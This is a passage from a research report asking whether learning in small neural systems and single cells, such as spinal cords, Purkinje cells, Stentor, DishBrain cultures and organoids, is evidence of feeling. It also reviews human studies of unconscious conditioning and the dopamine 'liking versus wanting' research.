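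A better reason to doubt that the cord feels is that its learning is so inflexible. It can lengthen a reflex but apparently can't learn an arbitrary action for an arbitrary reward. Whole insects learn more flexibly. Cockroaches learn mazes, and flies learn to approach or avoid almost any odour, depending on whether it came with reward or punishment. A headless cockroach would be as limited as the rat's cord. Still, inflexible learning is only indirect evidence that feeling is absent, since an animal could conceivably suffer without being able to do much about it.

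Others may deny that the cord has experiences because it has no brain, but whether their reason also excludes insects depends on what they think a brain contributes. If experience requires a cerebral cortex, insects are excluded too, because they have none. If it requires a centre that combines several senses and chooses what the whole animal does next, an insect's brain is a plausible candidate but the lower spinal cord is not. Size cannot justify excluding only the cord, because invertebrates learn with circuits that Grau and colleagues describe as far simpler than those in the spinal cord.

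By DanielLC's criterion, a spinal cord that really learns from punishment should feel pain. Anyone who is sure that the cord feels nothing should therefore reject the criterion, and experiments in which people become conditioned without noticing are another reason to doubt it. But certainty that the cord feels nothing is not very well founded, since it rests largely on the intuition that a reflex can't hurt and on reports from people who couldn't tell either way, because their brains are cut off from the cord.

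A more modest conclusion is easier to defend. If lengthening a reflex to avoid a shock is weak evidence of feeling in a rat's severed spinal cord, it should be equally weak evidence in an insect. The case for feeling in insects then has to rest on what they can do with their brains intact.

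## Learning in single cells and in neurons grown in a dish

The piece of rat spinal cord that learned to keep a leg raised was about six segments long and contained a great many neurons. Researchers have also looked for learning in much smaller systems. A single dendritic spine in the striatum can grow after a well-timed dose of dopamine, but this barely changes what its neuron does, so the smallest plausible learner is a whole cell.

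### A timed pause in one Purkinje cell

The most striking case within nervous systems comes from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps time and adjust movements. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone and then gets a puff of air in the eye, it learns to blink just before the puff. Large neurons called Purkinje cells control this blink. They fire almost constantly, which holds back the neurons that would close the eye. After training, some Purkinje cells stop firing partway through the tone, and the animal blinks.

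Each Purkinje cell has two main sources of excitation. More than 100,000 thin parallel fibres carry information about events such as the tone. A single climbing fibre, which wraps around the cell, fires when the puff arrives.

In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues replaced the tone and the puff with electrical stimulation of these fibres. Later papers describe the animals as decerebrate ferrets, whose forebrains had been surgically disconnected. The climbing fibre signal came roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds after the start of the parallel fibre signal, and after enough pairings the parallel fibre signal alone made the cell pause. According to *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, firing was lowest 75 milliseconds before the climbing fibre signal was due, whichever interval the researchers had used.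 A cell trained at 200 milliseconds would therefore be quietest about 125 milliseconds after the parallel fibre signal began.

The usual theory puts the timing outside the cell. If different parallel fibres are active at different moments during a tone, the cell only needs to weaken the synapses that were active shortly before the puff. Direct stimulation ruled out this explanation because it gave the cell no changing input that could mark the time during the interval. Nearby inhibitory interneurons could still have supplied the timing, but *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* reports that the learned pause persisted after a drug dose large enough to block their inhibition. The parallel fibres did stop triggering the pause when a drug blocked mGlu7, a receptor where they meet the Purkinje cell. The paper concludes that the cell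 itself measures the interval, stores it and later reproduces it.

This is good evidence that the timing doesn't come from the cell's inputs, but the evidence that the whole memory is inside the cell is weaker. Blocking a receptor shows that the pause needs that receptor, just as silencing a group of spinal neurons shows that recall needs those neurons, but neither result shows where the memory is stored. Nobody has identified the molecules that would store it. One hypothesis is that the parallel fibre signal starts a chain of chemical reactions and that training selects components whose speed matches the interval.

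If the hypothesis is right, the three-factor rule is incomplete. It adjusts only a synaptic weight, which is a single number, and a Purkinje cell would also have to store a duration.

The climbing fibre is relevant to Shulman's point about small regions because each Purkinje cell receives its own, whereas a patch of striatum shares its dopamine with tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons. The total signal to a Purkinje cell is tiny by the standards of a whole brain, but it is evidently enough for the cell to learn. The learning is classical conditioning, though, since the climbing fibre fires regardless of what the cell does. It is also hard to say what would make the signal bad for the cell when an electrode replaces the puff of air.

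### Paramecium and the baited wire

Single-celled organisms have to find food and avoid danger by themselves, so learning would be more obviously useful to them than to a Purkinje cell, which relies on other neurons for its input. Researchers have disputed for over a century whether single-celled organisms can learn that one event predicts another. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) argue that biologists dismissed the idea too quickly.

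In an early study of single cells, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings repeatedly irritated the pond organism *Stentor roeseli*. It bent away, then reversed the beating of its cilia (the hairs it uses to feed and swim), then contracted, and finally detached and swam away. A later team could not reproduce this result, but it had used a different species. A 2019 study of *S. roeseli* supported Jennings's findings.

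Other early results were less convincing. *Paramecium*, another single-celled pond organism, gets faster at escaping downwards from a narrow tube, and some psychologists took this to mean that it had linked its own movements with relief. But when researchers ran the test on *Stentor* with the exit at the top, the cells still swam downwards more and more often, although this didn't help them escape.

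Most of the argument concerns experiments by Beatrice Gelber, who began training *Paramecium* as a psychology student around 1950. She lowered a wire into a drop of fluid containing the cells, and on every third training trial she first coated it with bacteria, which they eat. After training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before. Cells that took the same tests without training showed no such increase, nor did cells trained only with a clean wire. She later found that the response was still present three hours after training if she spaced the trials out, but not if she ran them close together.

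Donald Jensen, a critic, thought the baited wire left bacteria behind and the cells were simply gathering where the food was. Gelber answered that she stirred the fluid between trials and that he had used far more bacteria than she had. Then the researchers Katz and Deterline repeated her main result, but found that it disappeared when they stirred the fluid vigorously just before the last test.

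Gershman and colleagues offer another explanation for the effect of stirring. Animals stop responding to a cue when rewards are as common without it as with it, and stirring spread the bacteria so that the wire no longer marked where they were. This is possible, but animals usually need many experiences to learn that a cue has become useless, whereas the response disappeared after one stir. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium* also gives more weight to a different result from the same pair, who got Gelber's effect even in complete darkness, when the cells could not have been responding to the sight of the wire or its shadow. Gershman and colleagues call Gelber's experiments convincing, which seems too generous because leftover food explains most of what she saw.

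*Classical conditioning in paramecia* (Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid, 1979) provides better evidence. The researchers tested cells one at a time, with a vibration from a loudspeaker as the cue and an electric shock as the punishment. A shock makes *Paramecium* jerk backwards and spin. The vibration had no such effect at first, but after repeated pairings the cells increasingly jerked during the vibration, before the shock came. Cells that received the vibrations and shocks at separate times showed no lasting increase. This control matters because shocks alone might make a cell jerk more readily. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* adds that the response lasted at least 24 hours and disappeared if the vibration kept coming without a shock. It also reports that other experiments with shock or heat found no evidence of learning.

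Amoebae may be able to do something similar. They normally crawl towards the negative end of an electric field. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) placed a chemical that attracts amoebae at the positive end, and many of them later crawled that way without the chemical.

### Taps on Stentor

The newest work uses *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped cell about a millimetre long. It anchors itself to a surface, filters food from the water, and shrinks into a ball when something disturbs it. It can't eat while contracted, so it would lose feeding time if it contracted at every harmless bump. If an experimenter taps its dish repeatedly, it stops contracting. This kind of learning, in which a response fades because a stimulus repeats, is called habituation.

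*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, from a group at Harvard, measures the effect on an unusually large scale. An automatic device tapped the dish 60 times, let the cells rest for one to five hours, and then tapped 60 more times. The researchers recorded 100 cells under each of 12 schedules. This table gives their median estimates, and the last column comes from the schedules with a one-hour rest.

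| Time between taps | Taps needed to halve the response | Response after the rest, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11.0 | 70% |
| 2 minutes | 11.8 | 47% |
| 3 minutes | 13.1 | 33% |

Burke and colleagues' mice needed far fewer rewards to learn when the rewards were further apart. *Stentor* needed about the same number of taps to habituate at every interval, but it stayed habituated longer after widely spaced taps. The comparison is loose because the intervals covered only a threefold range and habituation involves no reward.

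After an hour's rest, cells tapped once a minute habituated in about a third fewer taps in the second series than in the first. One of the paper's reviewers had long suspected that this only meant the cells were still partly habituated. To check, the researchers compared how fast the response was falling at moments when it was at the same level in both series. The rates still differed, and the reviewer accepted that the effect was real. So a single cell seems to keep at least two records of its past, one that fades as its response returns and another that makes it habituate faster next time.

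Habituation doesn't require a reinforcement signal, because nothing good or bad has to follow the tap. A second set of experiments at Harvard comes closer to testing learning from such a signal. According to the Russian news site Rambler, the researchers gave dishes of *Stentor* a weak tap, followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. The share of cells that contracted at the weak tap rose before it fell. It did not rise when the cells received only weak taps. Samuel Gershman, who led the work, told Refractor that he was surprised, partly because the evidence from other single-celled organisms "was controversial".

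The study had not been peer reviewed when these reports appeared. The comparison with weak taps alone also can't rule out the simpler explanation that strong taps make a cell more likely to contract in response to any stimulus. Giving other dishes the same weak and strong taps at unrelated times would separate the two explanations, as Hennessey and colleagues did with their unpaired cells. Habituation would produce the later fall in either case.

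*No brain required* (2026), an announcement from the University of California, San Francisco, attributes *Stentor*'s learning to molecular machinery like that in human neurons. But in the research behind it, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), drugs that stop cells from making new proteins caused *Stentor* to habituate faster, while in animals such drugs have the opposite effect. *Stentor* may well use many of the same molecules as neurons, but apparently not in the same way.

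### Spaced pulses and kidney cells

Even cells with no behaviour to change can respond differently to spaced and unspaced stimulation. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) studied two human cell lines, one from kidney and one from a tumour of nerve tissue, in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*. They gave the cells a gene that makes a light-producing protein whenever CREB, a molecule important for long-term memory in animals, switches certain genes on. They then trained the cells with pulses of chemicals that activate the same internal signals as learning does in neurons.

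Four short pulses about ten minutes apart produced more light, for longer, than one continuous pulse of the same total length. Blocking either CREB or ERK, an enzyme that acts before CREB, removed the difference.

A general chemical effect of spacing doesn't seem to explain the mice's results, even though the long interval in Burke and colleagues' main experiment was also ten minutes. Such an effect wouldn't distinguish between chocolate milk and sugar water, as the mice mostly did. The kidney cells also didn't link one event with another, and neither the pulses nor the light was good or bad for them. *Engineering Basal Cognition* proposes minimal genetic circuits that would produce habituation and the spacing effect. If a few genes can produce these forms of learning, they are very weak evidence that a cell feels anything.

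### A layer of neurons that plays Pong

DishBrain, from the Australian company Cortical Labs and its collaborators, is one of the closest attempts at the test DanielLC wanted, although its neurons grew in a flat layer and had never been part of a working cortex. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) connected the neurons to a version of the arcade game Pong, in which a paddle must hit a moving ball.

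Each culture started with roughly a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of the project. That is about ten times the number of neurons in a fruit fly. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a follow-up study, reports that the cells came from the cortex of mouse embryos or from human stem cells. They grew on a grid of electrodes that could stimulate them and record their activity.

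The game worked like this:

1. Pulses in one region of the culture indicated where the ball was. The position of the active electrode gave its height, and the rate of the pulses gave its distance from the paddle.
2. The computer measured activity in other regions. More activity in some moved the paddle up, and more in others moved it down.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a burst of pulses a tenth of a second long, the same every time.
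4. If the paddle missed, it received four seconds of stronger pulses at random places, and then a new ball.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute game with the remaining fifteen. In the later period, cultures of both kinds kept the ball in play for longer on average, missed the first ball less often and had more rallies of over three hits. Controls included electrode grids with no cells, cultures that controlled the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulation that moved the paddle using random noise. None showed the same improvement.

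A second comparison changed only the feedback. In one version, silence followed a miss instead of random pulses, and in another, the ball bounced back whether or not the paddle was there. Improvement over the session depended on the full feedback. This comparison is more informative than the first because all the cultures contained living neurons that received signals about the ball.

The cultures improved only slightly, however. Their rallies were still mostly very short, and gains from one session did not clearly carry over to the next. A million cells without a fruit fly's wiring learned much less than a fly does with a tenth as many neurons, so the number of cells is a poor guide to what a piece of nervous tissue can learn.

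### Feedback without a reward

The feedback included no reward in the ordinary sense. The slug's feeding ganglia had a reward nerve and the severed spinal cord had pain fibres, but a layer of cortical cells has neither. It also lacks the midbrain neurons that release dopamine, and nothing in its history makes a short regular burst good for it or random pulses bad.

Kagan and colleagues based the feedback on the free energy principle, a theory associated with Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. It holds that living systems act to make their sensory input more predictable. If neurons do this, a culture that can avoid random pulses by hitting the ball should hit it more often over time.

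The result fits the theory but doesn't establish it. The two kinds of feedback also differed in length and strength, so predictability may not be what mattered. A simpler mechanism could produce the same improvement: four seconds of random stimulation might disturb the connections between neurons, while a tenth of a second of regular pulses leaves them mostly unchanged. Patterns of activity that led to misses would then keep getting disrupted, and patterns that led to hits would survive. The culture would improve without predicting anything and without any synapse receiving a signal of success or failure.

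This would still count as instrumental learning, as it did in the slug and the spinal cord. But the consequences were good or bad only in the game, and the experimenters had decided which activity meant "up". If they had swapped the two directions before training, the activity that hit the ball would have missed it.

### The dispute over "sentience"

The title's claim that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience" quickly drew objections. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Balci, Ben Hamed and a large group of neuroscientists argued that the experiment gave no grounds for it. Sentience usually means the ability to feel, and in debates about animals it often means the ability to feel pleasure and pain. A small change in how often a paddle hits a ball is not evidence of feeling. The group also worried that exaggerated claims would mislead the public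 about what such cultures are.

Kagan and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had defined "sentience" as responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, and that they had not claimed the cultures were conscious. They urged researchers to agree on terms.

The reply answers the charge of overclaiming only for readers who look up the definition of "sentient". *Stentor* would also be sentient under that definition, because it responds to taps through an internal process that adapts. A thermostat that adjusts itself to a draughty room might be too. A definition that broad has no bearing on whether anything can suffer. The critics were right about the word, but the experiment's lack of evidence for feeling doesn't show that feeling is absent. DishBrain is modest evidence for the third step of this report's argument, that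 a subsystem can learn, and it doesn't address the fourth.

### Training organoids

Neural organoids are small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. They have more of the structure of a developing brain than a flat culture does. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* cites work in which their electrical activity resembled an EEG, a recording made from electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have also begun to train organoids.

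Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023), in *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, turned recordings of people pronouncing Japanese vowels into patterns of electrical pulses and sent them into human brain organoids. A computer program then learned to identify the speaker from the organoids' activity. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 80% over two days. The organoids got no feedback about right and wrong answers, so only the program learned from its mistakes. But the organoids seem to have changed too, because a drug that interferes with synaptic plasticity prevented the improvement.

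In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, first released as a preprint in 2024, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave mouse organoids the task of balancing a virtual pole on a moving cart. When the pole fell too soon, the organoid received a burst of fast pulses at selected neurons. In one condition, a reinforcement learning program chose the neurons based on which choices had helped before. In another, the choice was random, and in a third, there were no training pulses. Most organoids did better with the program's choices than in either of the other conditions.

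The random condition is a strong control because it shows that stimulation alone wasn't enough. But it also shows that the choice of pulses mattered, which makes it less clear whether the organoid or the program was learning. The program tracked the organoid's performance and searched for pulses that improved it. The tissue must have changed for this to succeed, but it did not have to register that the pole had fallen or that falling was bad. If an organoid improved under a fixed reward, that would be better evidence that the organoid itself learned from consequences.

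### Birch's proposals for organoids

If learning doesn't show whether an organoid feels anything, regulators need another sign. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposes one in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to have valenced experiences, those that feel good or bad.

Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and is sufficient for designing precautions. If there is some reason for concern but too little evidence to make the system a candidate, he calls it an investigation priority and recommends more research. He argues that precautions for a candidate should be proportionate to the risk, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens to help judge what is proportionate.

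The usual evidence of feeling is unavailable for organoids, because a ball of tissue can't guard a wound or choose a painkiller. Birch therefore looks to the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls arousal. Some scientists think that the brainstem, including the midbrain at its top, is enough for basic feelings, while others think that a cortex is necessary. Birch proposes treating an organoid as a sentience candidate if it develops, or connects to, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. Researchers now join organoids of different brain regions together, which makes this possibility less remote.

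The rule treats learning and feeling as almost entirely separate. An organoid with a working brainstem would meet it without having learned anything, while a layer of cortical cells would not, even if it played Pong well. The rule can't be a general test, because insects have no brainstem like ours and Birch counts them as candidates for sentience on other evidence. It would also do little to protect cortical tissue if a cortex can have experiences by itself. But regulators can check whether tissue meets the rule before an experiment begins, which they couldn't do with a test based on learning.

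## Learning without reported experience, and feeling without dopamine

It is hard to check in an organoid whether learning and feeling are separate, because an organoid can't report feelings. People can, so psychologists have looked for cases in which someone learns from events without reporting any experience of them. Other researchers, working mostly with rats, have looked for signs of pleasure that remain after dopamine is lost.

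### Blinking without knowing why

People, like ferrets, learn to blink at a tone that comes before a puff of air to the eye. In delay conditioning, the tone is still playing when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops half a second or more before the puff, so the brain has to link the puff to a tone that has already ended.

Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical-Conditioning and Brain Systems*, compared delay conditioning with trace conditioning, which leaves a gap between the sound and the puff. One sound came before the puff and another came without it, and people who blinked more at the first had learned. Afterwards, a questionnaire showed who had noticed how the sounds and the puff were related. People who hadn't noticed still learned with the delay procedure, but only those who had noticed learned with the gap. According to *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning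 and memory consolidation*, patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for conscious memories, learned at a normal rate with the delay procedure but failed with the gap. Clark and Squire concluded that the cerebellum and brainstem can manage delay conditioning without conscious knowledge, but not trace conditioning.

Each group had only three to eight people. The commentary *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus* also stresses how hard it is to assess what someone was aware of. Most other laboratories have not found the same pattern. In *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, Lovibond lists six earlier studies in which only people who knew the relation learned it, whether or not there was a gap.

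In Lovibond's own experiment, a cover story led 166 students to think they were judging how loud a tone was compared with some spoken letters. Extra puffs without a tone helped to disguise the pattern. On a five-question test afterwards, 114 students scored four or five and counted as aware. They learned better than the other 52, by about the same margin with both procedures. The unaware students nearly showed a significant effect, but it shrank when Lovibond counted only the 37 lowest scorers as unaware. Thirty-seven people are too few to rule out a small effect, but if knowledge made no difference, the effect should not have shrunk as knowledge fell.

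The answer may also depend on which response researchers measure. In *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014) trained people to expect something unpleasant after one stimulus but not another. The 18 who couldn't say which was which showed no learned change in how well their skin conducted electricity, a measure of sweating, but their startle reflex had changed.

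Even if Clark and Squire are right, their volunteers lacked only the knowledge that one event predicted another. Like the amnesic patient H. M., they were awake, heard the sounds and felt the puff of air.

### Tones and smells during sleep

Sleep is a harder test, because a sleeper may not experience the events at all. Decades of attempts to teach people words in their sleep have mostly failed, according to *Neural Dynamics of Associative Learning during Human Sleep*, but simpler associations seem to form.

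In 2012, researchers in Israel played two tones to sleeping volunteers. They followed one tone with the pleasant smell of deodorant or shampoo, and the other with the smell of rotten fish or carrion. Awake or asleep, people take larger sniffs of pleasant smells than of foul ones, so the researchers could test for learning by playing a tone alone and measuring the sniff. To confirm that the volunteers were asleep, a technician who didn't know the study's purpose checked their brain recordings for signs of waking.

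In the main result, which comes from 20 people, sniffs were about 9% larger after the tone that had been paired with pleasant smells. This result excludes all data after the first sign of waking near a pairing. The difference was still there in the morning, although only six people had slept undisturbed through every pairing. The volunteers did not know they had learned anything.

The smell came after the tone had stopped, so this was trace conditioning, which on Clark and Squire's account requires conscious knowledge. Either the account is wrong or the sleepers experienced the tones and smells and then forgot them. Forgetting is plausible, since people forget most of their dreams by morning. In a second experiment, the learned difference was more than three times as large in REM sleep as in other sleep, and dreams tend to be most vivid in REM sleep. The brain recordings are good evidence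 that the volunteers were asleep, but sleeping people may still feel something.

### Choices guided by unseen cues

Learning to blink or sniff at a tone is classical conditioning, which doesn't meet DanielLC's criterion. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008) reported instrumental learning from cues that people can't see.

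Researchers showed 20 volunteers in a scanner abstract symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds each, masked by scrambled patterns before and after. They told the volunteers to follow their intuition after each symbol and either play safe, for no gain or loss, or take a risk. Depending on the symbol, the risk won them a pound, lost them a pound or made no difference. By the end of a 120-trial session, the volunteers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they won £7.50 on average. When they later saw the symbols unmasked, they preferred the ones that had won them money, though nobody recognised any. Activity in the lower part of the striatum followed the prediction errors calculated from each person's choices using a standard learning formula.

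To check that the symbols were invisible, the researchers flashed pairs of masked symbols and asked the volunteers whether the two differed. The volunteers were right 48% of the time. The researchers had excluded two other people who could describe parts of the symbols. Both had won unusually large amounts, so even a partial view may help a great deal. The researchers ran these checks before and after the learning task, so they couldn't detect a brief glimpse during it. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, later reported the same kind of learning, but only when people attended to the place where the cue appeared.

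Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, set the display time separately for each person, checked awareness on every trial, and found no learning. In case the delay between cue and outcome had prevented learning, they ran a second experiment in which the cue, response and outcome overlapped. They also replaced money with a more basic kind of reward. Participants again did not learn to approach the good cues and avoid the bad ones. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, then repeated the 2008 experiment with its original design, after registering their plan in advance. FORRT's database of replications lists this as a failed replication of *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

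The group's next study, *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024), directly compared masked symbols with visible ones. After every choice, the researchers asked people whether the symbol had been symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer, even a hunch. If someone was both right and confident, the researchers counted the trial as aware and left it out. They measured learning with d′, which is zero when people respond to good and bad symbols in the same way. It averaged 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones. The masked result was about 17 times more likely if people had learned nothing than if learning had produced an effect of the size the researchers expected. People who had already learned from visible symbols also couldn't use that knowledge once the symbols were masked.

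People might learn something that their choices don't show, like the mice whose dopamine responded to the tone although they never licked early. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* by measuring how much the heart slowed after feedback. People's hearts normally slow more after bad feedback than after good, but in this study they did so only when people had seen the symbol. Habitual responses also seem to require seeing the symbol consciously. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) gave people 400 training trials with visible symbols. Masked symbols did not trigger the trained responses in the 75 people they analysed.

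It now looks fairly unlikely that people can learn what to do from a cue they can't see, though they may still form simpler associations. Greenwald and De Houwer (2017), in *Unconscious Conditioning*, showed people strings of consonants, too briefly for most of them to perceive, and followed each string with a word from one of two categories. People became more accurate at sorting a word when its usual string came first.

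It is harder to say why instrumental learning fails. Masking hides a cue by disrupting how the brain processes it, so the signal may be too weak to learn from, whether or not it is experienced. The wins and losses were also visible in all of these experiments, so they provide evidence about unseen cues but not about unfelt rewards, and the argument about small regions depends on rewards.

The result also can't simply be extended to isolated tissue. If all learning from consequences required awareness, the slug's feeding ganglia would be aware in their dish, and so would a rat's severed spinal cord. Skora and colleagues suggest a narrower explanation, in which consciousness helps to combine information across distant parts of the brain and over time. A person has to do this when using a symbol to decide whether to press a key, but a ganglion with a reward nerve attached doesn't, and the slug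 experiment had no cue to perceive.

### Open-ended learning as a marker of consciousness

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, Israeli researchers who study the evolution of consciousness, think that what they call unlimited associative learning is a sign of consciousness, but that simple conditioning is not. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* describes it as learning in which the number of possible associations is practically limitless. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features of it. They predict that people can't learn in any of these ways about a cue they are unaware of, though simpler learning might still be possible.

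| Feature | What the animal can learn | What might survive without awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Compound cues | That a particular combination of colour, sound and smell means danger | Telling simple cues apart |
| New cues | About something with no inborn or learned meaning | Telling simple cues apart |
| Second-order conditioning | That one cue predicts another cue, which predicts food | Linking a single cue directly to food |
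| Trace conditioning | About a cue that has ended before the outcome comes | Delay conditioning |
| Quick revaluation | That something good has turned bad, or the reverse | Slowly linking a cue or an act with reward |

Birch and colleagues list eight capacities that they think most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness in a living organism. These are sharing information widely within the brain, binding features into objects, selective attention, representing the world and the body, integrating information over time, evaluating things as good or bad, acting through a body, and telling oneself apart from everything else. They argue that unlimited associative learning requires all eight. For example, an animal could hardly learn to avoid a black-and-yellow buzzing thing without binding its colours and sound into one object and picking that object out from the background.

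Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates can learn in this way, along with octopuses and their relatives and some arthropods, including fruit flies. They think the sea slug *Aplysia* probably can't, though in work with Birch they call claims of absence very tentative. The evidence is incomplete even for the animals they include, because researchers had tested the abilities separately, often in different experiments. On this view, the learning of a slug's ganglia or a severed spinal cord isn't evidence for or against feeling in either, because Birch and colleagues treat the marker's presence as evidence of feeling but don't treat its absence as evidence against it.

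Some critics think an animal could have the marker without being conscious. On higher-order theories of consciousness, a state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state, and an animal might have all eight capacities without doing so. Birch and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this self-representation to be necessary. *How to Live in the Moment* (2025), a critique of evolutionary arguments about consciousness, argues that theories about the function of consciousness must rest mainly on experiments with people and other animals. Such experiments could at least test the predictions in the table.

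The results so far fit the predictions only partly. In the sleep experiment, the sleepers managed trace conditioning, which is a problem if they really had no experience of the tones. Skora and colleagues' results suggest that the line between learning that needs awareness and learning that doesn't is in the wrong place for a different reason. People needed to see the symbols even though the task used single symbols, fixed outcomes and no chains of cues. *The value of consciousness* (2025) concludes that even this simple instrumental learning depends on consciousness, and conjectures that animals have to feel rewards to make full use of them. The first claim is reasonable for humans, with the reservation about weak signals. But the experiments can't support the conjecture, because the rewards were never hidden. Birch and colleagues said only that simple learning from reward *might* survive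 without awareness, so its failure to do so doesn't refute them.

The marker is also difficult to apply to part of an animal. Birch and colleagues consider the objection that an AI system might learn in an open-ended way without being conscious. They answer that the marker applies to abilities that evolved in living organisms, and that an AI system owes its abilities to the organisms that designed it. They compare this with a virus, which can reproduce without being alive only because it has a living host. A region of cortex that takes part in open-ended learning similarly depends on the rest of the brain, so we can infer very little about the region from what the whole animal can learn.

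### Liking without wanting

Dopamine does not produce pleasure, although most neuroscientists thought it did until the late 1980s. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues thought so too, until experiments on rats changed their minds. If dopamine did produce pleasure, a region's share of the dopamine signal might be a rough guide to how much pleasure the region could feel.

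Berridge's group needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on whether the rat chose to eat, so they put a drop of liquid directly into its mouth and watched its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter quinine. In 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson reported that rats still reacted normally to pleasant tastes after a toxin had destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains, even though such rats lose the drive to seek food.

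Berridge and Robinson call the surviving reaction "liking", the pleasure of getting a reward, and the lost drive "wanting", the pull that makes an animal go after it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, they point out that if dopamine caused pleasure, a brain that had become more sensitive to dopamine should enjoy drugs more and need less of them. Addiction doesn't seem to work that way, and it makes more sense if addicts come to want the drug more without liking it more.

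Dopamine may not be essential for learning about rewards either. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes mice genetically engineered to be unable to make it. They were normally too inactive to learn a maze, but after a dose of caffeine they explored a T-shaped one with food in it. The next day, after a drug restored their dopamine, they knew where the food was. They must have learned this without dopamine, so some learning from reward must use another signal.

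*Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, concludes that changing dopamine doesn't reliably change how much animals or people like a reward, but it does change how hard animals will work for one.

Some evidence suggests that dopamine does affect pleasure. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) discusses studies in which rats take shorter bursts of licks when a sugar solution is weaker. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor has the same effect, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. However, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* argues that licking measures wanting as well as liking, because a rat has to approach a spout and choose to drink from it. That seems right, but it means the case for pleasure without dopamine depends entirely on the facial reactions.

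Dopamine tracks what is pleasant. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025) reports recordings from the nucleus accumbens of rats as they tasted sugar or quinine. When one sugar trial and one quinine trial are picked at random, the dopamine response is higher for sugar about 81% of the time. This is compatible with Berridge's view, because a signal can track how good something is without making it feel good.

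The more serious doubt is whether the faces show pleasure. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that rats whose forebrains have been disconnected and infants born without most of the forebrain still make the characteristic faces at sweet tastes. The review takes this as a strong hint that lower parts of the brain contribute to the experience of pleasure. Someone who thinks experience requires a cortex will instead conclude that the face is a reflex, in which case the reaction of a rat without dopamine doesn't prove pleasure either. The face is better evidence in an intact rat than in one with a disconnected forebrain, because the rest of the brain is there to feel the taste. People can also say what they enjoy, and changing their dopamine seems to have little reliable effect on how much they like things.

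Where researchers have traced liking in the forebrain, it depends more on the location and the chemical than on the amount of tissue. Morphine injected into the nucleus accumbens makes rats show more of the positive reactions. This fits David Pearce's remark about small areas that can produce delight, though it doesn't establish that those areas themselves feel delight.

If liking and wanting are separate, a patch of striatum could receive plenty of dopamine, change its synapses and help the animal pursue a reward without contributing to pleasure. Its dopamine would then be a poor measure of its pleasure, which is also a reason to doubt that welfare depends on the amount of reinforcement. The facial reaction to sugar doesn't have to be learned, which supports RyanCarey's objection to tying pleasure to learning.

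### What a missing report can show

All of the human experiments on learning rely on people reporting, or failing to report, what they noticed. Reber (2013) observes that defining a kind of memory by the absence of awareness means trying to prove a negative. Some researchers instead define kinds of memory by brain region, with conscious memory being whatever the hippocampus and neighbouring regions do. This definition is precise, but we can't use it to determine whether the other regions have experiences.

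Asking better questions helps establish whether a whole person was aware of something. Skora and colleagues asked about every trial and counted hunches as awareness, and it would be strange for someone to see a symbol clearly and keep denying it. Questioning doesn't work for a part of a person, such as a severed spinal cord, which can't answer.

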